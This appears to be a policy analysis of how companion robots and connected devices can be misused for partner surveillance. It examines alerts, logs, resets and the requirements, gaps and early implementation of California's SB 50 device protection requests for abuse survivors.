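Alerts can protect one person and endanger another. An alert that Paul has opened the camera is useful to Marta. But if the robot notifies Paul when Marta checks the log or blocks his phone, he learns that she suspects him. Survivors in the American interviews feared this kind of notice.

The robot should never report that someone has read the log. A light that comes on for every remote viewer from the first day is safer than an alert that an abuse survivor has to turn on, because the abuser has no reason to blame the survivor for the light. The light could still cause harm indirectly, since an abuser who dislikes it may tape over it or buy a hidden camera instead.

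Logs present a similar conflict. Alshehri and colleagues note that a permanent history can preserve evidence and make it harder for an abuser to deny what happened, but it can also reveal a survivor's plans to leave. Keeping two kinds of record would resolve much of this conflict. The robot should keep a record of Paul's remote access that nobody can delete, and let Marta delete her own question about women's shelters without leaving a trace for him to find.

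A physical reset, the most drastic safeguard, lets a survivor of abuse remove every account holder without a password, but anyone else in the house can use it too. An abuser or a thief could erase the robot, register it again and become the only account holder.

A reset can also destroy evidence. Ring lets customers reset their encryption if they have lost every means of recovering their keys, but no one can open their old videos afterward. A survivor who reset the encryption in a hurry might lose recordings that a court needed, and an abuser who controlled the account might reset it to destroy the evidence.

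For urgent cases, a switch that only stops remote access would be better than a reset because it would erase nothing, and a survivor could use it while deciding what to save. A survivor who lives with the abuser would still be in danger if he noticed the switch. The maker could also keep a sealed copy of the access log for a year after any reset and release it only to a court or to a resident who appears in it.

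### California's device protection request

California's SB 50 lets survivors ask the company for help instead of changing the device themselves. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. The law covers almost any device that can connect to the internet, so it should apply to companion robots, but not to those that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports.

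Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), a device protection request must include four things:

1. Evidence of the abuse, such as a restraining order, a police report, or a signed affidavit from a licensed health professional, a social worker or a victim services provider. The law does not require a conviction.
2. Evidence that the survivor has exclusive legal possession or control of the device.
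3. The identity of the device.
4. The name of the person whose access the survivor wants to end.

A representative or someone who cares for a victim, such as a parent, can file the request. The company may not charge a fee, ask another account holder for approval or add requirements of its own. It must act within two business days of receiving a complete request, and must destroy the survivor's documents within 90 days.

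The company must not tell the abuser that it has ended his access. The original bill would instead have required the company to tell the survivor when it planned to notify him. The Assembly's privacy committee warned in its analysis that leaving is the most dangerous time for a victim, and in June 2025 it replaced that provision with the ban. The abuser will still notice when his app stops working. The law also gives survivors no right to choose the hour his access ends, which could matter to someone who needs to leave the house first.

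If a survivor completes a request on a Friday, a company with two business days to respond may not have to act until Tuesday. In *SB 1000*, an analysis of an earlier bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered two business days too long for a survivor who needed a car to escape immediate danger. Someone whose abuser is watching through a robot may need help just as quickly.

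A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device. Injured people, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can sue, and a plaintiff who wins can recover court costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. An abuser who keeps using a device after the company has cut him off faces the same penalty. According to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 50* (2025), some media and technology companies wanted the penalty to apply to each request instead, arguing that one security system may include several cameras. Their proposal would lower the maximum penalty for one request covering six cameras from $15,000 to $2,500.

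### Who has exclusive possession?

The second requirement excludes many people who need help. A survivor who still lives with the abuser will rarely have exclusive possession of the robot. Someone who has separated may not have exclusive possession either, if both names are on the receipt and the divorce court hasn't yet divided the couple's property.

The law accepts a divorce decree, a restraining order or any other document that indicates exclusive use, care, possession or control of the device. A restraining order may therefore satisfy the first two requirements by itself. A survivor who has avoided the police and the courts could show the abuse with a counsellor's affidavit, but would still need something to show control of the device. A lease in only the survivor's name might work, but the law doesn't explicitly include leases.

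Without the requirement, an abuser could have his partner removed from the account by making a false accusation, because the company's support staff can't determine which of two people is telling the truth.

A more limited remedy could require less proof. For example, anyone who could show that they lived at the address might ask the company to suspend everyone's remote viewing, including their own, for 30 days. A false request would do little harm, because it would give nobody control of the robot. An abuser would still notice that remote viewing had stopped, so a request would be safer after a separation than before one.

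### Cutting access or explaining a reset

The other limit is that the company doesn't have to cut off the abuser itself. It can instead tell the survivor how to reset the device to its factory settings or otherwise remove all account holders. The reset method must work without a password for anyone physically near the device.

The original bill required companies to end the abuser's access and did not let them send reset instructions instead. Later analyses described the reset as a fallback. The California Legislature's *SB 50* (2025), written for the Assembly's vote, says it was for a company "unable to terminate access". The final law has no such condition, so a company that could easily remove the abuser may send instructions instead. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 50* (2025) says the Assembly's amendments "loosen the obligations" on companies.

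The difference hardly matters for a light bulb, but resetting a companion robot may erase its memory, its access log and the settings that an older person depends on. The law doesn't require the company to save evidence first. Nor does it explicitly require the company to delete transcripts already stored under the abuser's account, so he might lose the robot but keep months of his former partner's conversations.

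A reset also requires someone to be near the device. A survivor who has fled to a shelter can't press a button on a robot at home, even if a court has awarded her the house.

### Eleven months of SB 50

There appear to be no published figures on how many people have made device protection requests, how many companies have refused them, or how often companies cut off an abuser instead of sending instructions. There also appears to be no public court decision or penalty under the law. That could mean that companies are complying, or that few survivors know about the law.

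Amazon, at least, has set up a process for survivors who want to end an abuser's access to a device. Its *California Device Protection Request* lists the documents Amazon accepts and directs survivors to the general device support page, where they select "Contact Us". Amazon promises either to end the abuser's access or to explain how to reset the device, but does not explain how it chooses between them.

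Before the law took effect, advocates doubted that survivors would have enough help with the paperwork. Local News Matters quotes Casey Gwinn, the founder of Alliance for HOPE International, which supported the bill, as saying, "We don't have people who are paid to help survivors with this." It also reports that Google's Nest and Amazon's Ring and Blink did not respond to questions about the law. California has about 39 million people, but its justice department expected to need only one permanent analyst to help survivors file requests, at a cost of $167,000 in the 2026–27 financial year.

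Response times alone would be a poor measure of success. A company could comply fully with the law by answering every request within two business days with reset instructions, without ever removing an abuser's access itself. To find out whether survivors are safer, someone would have to ask them a few months later whether the abuser had regained access, whether they had lost evidence, and what he did when his app stopped working.
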